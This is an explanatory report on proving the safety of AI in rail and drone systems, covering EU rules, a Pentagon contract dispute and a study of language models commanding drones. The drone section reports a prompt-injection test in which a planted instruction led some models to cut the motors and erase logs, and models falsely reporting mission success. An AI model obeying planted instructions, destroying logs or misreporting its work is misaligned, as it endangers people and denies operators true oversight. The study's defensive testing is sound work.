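The German project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022, worked on how to prove that learned perception is safe enough for driverless regional trains. Its researchers defined the conditions in which the train would run, listed the ways learned perception could fall short, and matched each weakness with measurements and countermeasures for a safety case. A weakness might be too few training images of people in dark clothing. The project produced methods to support approval but did not produce an approved train.

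In a 2023 paper, Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska tried to calculate the risk of a design for slow, fully automatic freight trains. The design has three independent modules, each with two detection channels, and a voter that combines their results. Using statistics and a mathematical model of the design, they found that the hazard rate could be acceptable in some settings, under assumptions they considered reasonable.

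As with any double check, the result depends on the modules failing independently. Fog, for example, could hide an obstacle from all three at once. Using different types of sensor helps, but an assessor still has to ask which conditions affect them all.

The railway software standard EN 50716 offers little support for using a neural network in a highly critical function. Its predecessor, EN 50128, rated one use of AI, fault correction, as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. EN 50716 has provisions on machine learning, but developers are still expected to trace requirements through the design to the code and tests. As with automatic driving, a supplier can leave the speed and distance limits to ETCS, but the camera still needs its own safety evidence.

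### Does the EU AI Act require a human in charge?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For most systems, the article requires only this supervision. The exception is some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, where at least two people must separately verify the result before anyone acts on it.

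Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the machines that drone and rail regulators approve. The Act lists drones and rail products among goods that already have their own EU safety laws, and only a few of its articles apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws. Article 108 sets this duty for aviation, and EASA cites it as a basis for NPA 2025-07. Article 106 sets the same duty for rail. Legislators chose this route so that manufacturers would not need two approvals for the same equipment. A railway that used AI to rank job applicants would still have to follow the Act itself.

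The arrangement leaves EASA room to interpret. According to mefby, EASA designed both remote oversight and the independent oversight system to satisfy Article 14. But Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons, which a machine monitoring another machine does not provide. EASA can reply that people design the monitor and set its limits. If the Commission accepts that argument for level 3B, people will oversee the system's design but not its flights.

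The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Drone and train manufacturers will not have to comply with Article 14 on either date, because their obligations will come from the sector rules.

The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover weapons. A company that sells the same surveillance drone to an army and a police force cannot use the exclusion for the drones it sells to the police.

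### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy meant to make the US military "AI-first". It ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. This pace is hard to reconcile with the aviation approach, which requires separate safety evidence for each new version of a model. Thirty days is probably too short to test a model that recommends targets, though it may be enough for one that drafts reports.

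Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using, refused the contract terms. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company supported military uses of AI except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence, but said that today's best models were not reliable enough to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

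The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. The next day, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic sued in March. Within weeks, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

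By their own accounts, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who could change the Pentagon's plans, but barely about the plans themselves. The Pentagon has a good argument that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations, since a company sees little of the battlefield and answers to its owners. Anthropic's point about reliability is also strong, and "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because no US statute requires a person to choose each target and the executive can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself. A contract is a poor place for a safety rule, but a supplier may see no better one while the public rules leave "appropriate" judgment undefined.

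### What happens when a language model commands a drone

A language model can turn a plain request into a series of commands, even for tasks no programmer foresaw. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested how far a model can be trusted to command a drone. Their program, DroneServer, gives the model 98 functions, such as taking off, flying to a point or reading the battery. The model chooses which functions to use and in what order, and the autopilot carries out each command and keeps the aircraft stable.

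DroneServer treats the model as an "untrusted commander". Before a command reaches the aircraft, fixed software checks that the sender has permission, that the aircraft is in a suitable state, and that the speed, altitude and position are within limits. It also compares the target with a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. The model cannot override these limits. If the checks themselves break down, the server blocks the command. But it never blocks an emergency landing or return, so that the aircraft can still reach a safe state.

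The operator wrote the mission in a paragraph of plain English, and the model then issued commands without needing a person to approve each one. On real aircraft, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors without going through the server or the model.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Six routine missions in simulation, 11 models | Eight models passed at least 90% of trials on one autopilot and seven on another |
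| The same, with a ten-second hover also scored | One model and three models |
| Find the nearest hospital on a map, fly there and return | 37 of 51 trials passed |
| Order to fly 50 km away, outside the geofence | No aircraft left in 110 trials |
| Planted instruction to cut the motors and erase the logs | Two of 11 models carried out a destructive command |
| Small real drones inside netted cages | 25 of 27 scored trials passed |

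Only 26 of 110 flights hovered for the requested ten seconds, give or take two. This is because a model has no clock and can let time pass only by calling another function.

The geofence did much better. In 48 of the 110 trials the model sent no command to leave the fenced area, and in the other 62 the server refused the command. An older program without a geofence let the aircraft out in nine of 30 trials. The 62 refusals show only that the fence fails less than about 5% of the time, with 95% confidence. A better reason to rely on the fence is that it is a short, fixed check, which engineers can inspect and test in a way they cannot with the model.

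Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all the tests themselves. They also changed some limits along the way and repeated failed flights but not successful ones, so some pass rates are probably too high. They disclose this and give many of the original figures.

The weakest safeguard was a confirmation step. When a model sends a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server replies with a warning and a one-time code, and acts only if the model sends the code back. This stopped accidental and forged commands, but Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off followed the planted instruction and returned the code in all ten of its trials. With reasoning switched on, it refused every time. The step asks the model to check its own command, much as one signaller at Bad Aibling held both of the posts that were meant to check each other. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a button that the operator presses,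 on a channel the model cannot read or write to, but they have not built one.

Operators also need information that does not come from the model. The model's closing message reported success in 62 of the 124 failed trials. In 28 of those 62, the server had sent a false or misleading status, often "success" when it had accepted a movement command but the drone had not yet moved. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the claim. One message said the mission was complete but also gave the drone's position, which was 1,209 metres from its launch point.

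### One spoken command

Suppose an operator says, "Fly sixty metres north, then land." DroneServer takes written requests, so a speech recogniser would have to come first. Suppose it hears "sixteen". The steps below add an approval button of the kind that Ramos Silva and Burke recommend:

1. The recogniser passes the text "Fly sixteen metres north, then land" to the language model.
2. The model reads the drone's position and calls the function for flying to a point, with a target 16 metres to the north.
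3. The server checks the command. The target is inside the geofence and the altitude and speed are allowed, so the command passes.
4. A screen that the model cannot alter shows the target on a map, with the distance. The operator sees 16 metres instead of 60 and refuses.
5. The operator repeats the request, the corrected target passes the same checks, and the operator approves it.
6. The server sends the command to the autopilot, and the drone flies north.
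7. When the drone's position data show that it has arrived, the server reports this and accepts the command to land.

The fixed checks cannot catch the misheard number because both distances are safe, and only the operator knows which one is right. The screen serves the same purpose as a train driver's read-back of an order, and it fails in the same way if the operator has chosen the wrong field.

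Step 7 prevents a fault that occurred in trials. In 20 trials, the largest group of failures, the server reported success as soon as it accepted a movement command, and the model gave its next command without checking that the drone had arrived. With this fault, the drone in this example might land well short of the field.

An operator who had to approve every movement would soon get bored and start pressing the button without looking. It would be more sensible to approve a whole route at once and ask again only if the model proposes a change. This gives the model a standing permission, whose limits the server can enforce.

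Stopping the drone must not depend on the model. A model typically takes 0.6 to 3.1 seconds to respond, with no upper limit. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 6 to 31 metres in that time, and cutting the motors through the model takes two responses. The operator therefore needs a separate stop control. Under Part 107, a remote pilot must also be able to take command of the drone, whatever software is flying it.

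### An assistant that finds the rules

Language models can also help people prepare or review an application to fly. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about SORA and similar European assessments, and can turn the details of a planned flight into structured data for an early assessment. The assistant does not approve anything, and a person remains responsible for the conclusions.

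Conventional software first searches a fixed collection of EASA texts. It converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, compares them for similarity of meaning, and combines this with a search for matching words. The language model then writes an answer using only the passages found, and cites them. If the passages do not support an answer, the assistant is supposed to withhold one. A reviewer can see which passages the model was given because the search results are stored.

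Citations make invented rules easier to spot, but an answer can cite a real rule and omit its exception. Immordino and colleagues note that in earlier evaluations of such systems, many answers were wrong or incomplete because the search missed a passage. They split the main regulatory text by hand, one article or piece of guidance at a time, to avoid separating a rule from its conditions.

The handling of tables carries another risk. A language model, ChatGPT 5.2, rewrites each table as prose before it enters the collection, and the assistant then uses that prose as evidence. SORA relies heavily on tables, including the one used to determine the SAIL from ground and air risk. If the model swapped two values while rewriting that table, the assistant could give the wrong level with a valid citation. A reviewer should therefore check the original table as well as the passage on the screen.

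EASA's general advice on tools gives a sensible test for this kind of assistant. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but if an organisation relies on unverified output, the tool needs scrutiny in proportion to the risk. An applicant who uses the assistant to find a rule and then reads the rule is checking its output, whereas an authority that copied its proposed SAIL into a decision would be relying on it unchecked.

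### Advice, or action within limits?

One argument for keeping language models advisory is that regulators are limited in what they can assess. Ramos Silva and Burke report that EASA's draft concept paper would treat a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because its user cannot control how the supplier trained it. EASA would allow such a model only up to level D, and only if it could contribute to no more than a slight loss of safety. Keeping the model advisory also gives a person time to notice strange advice.

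People often accept wrong advice, though, and labelling the model advisory does not change the result. If an operator approves 200 routine commands a day without reading them, the model is in effect flying the drone. Fixed limits do not depend on the operator's attention, and they held every time in these experiments. The one safeguard that passed through the model did not always hold.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chat with UAV*, limit the model in another way. One language model plans the task and another carries it out, choosing commands from a predefined library. They report that this raised the task success rate by 30% compared with using a single model. The library prevents the model from inventing a manoeuvre, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

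Whether a model can be used under these rules depends largely on whether someone can write down in advance everything the machine must not do, in terms a simple program can check. For a drone in an empty netted cage, a boundary and a speed limit cover nearly all of it. Over a town, a drone can stay inside its permitted area and still descend onto a playground, and a weapon can obey its limits on time and area while its software picks the wrong vehicle. It is therefore reasonable to let a model act within fixed limits on a drone surveying a fenced field, with a person approving anything irreversible through a separate channel. It is not yet reasonable to let a model choose whom to attack, because no simple check can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

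For fixed tasks, it may be best to leave out the language model. An ordinary script using the same functions passed all eight routine and safety missions it flew, faster than the models and with exact timing.
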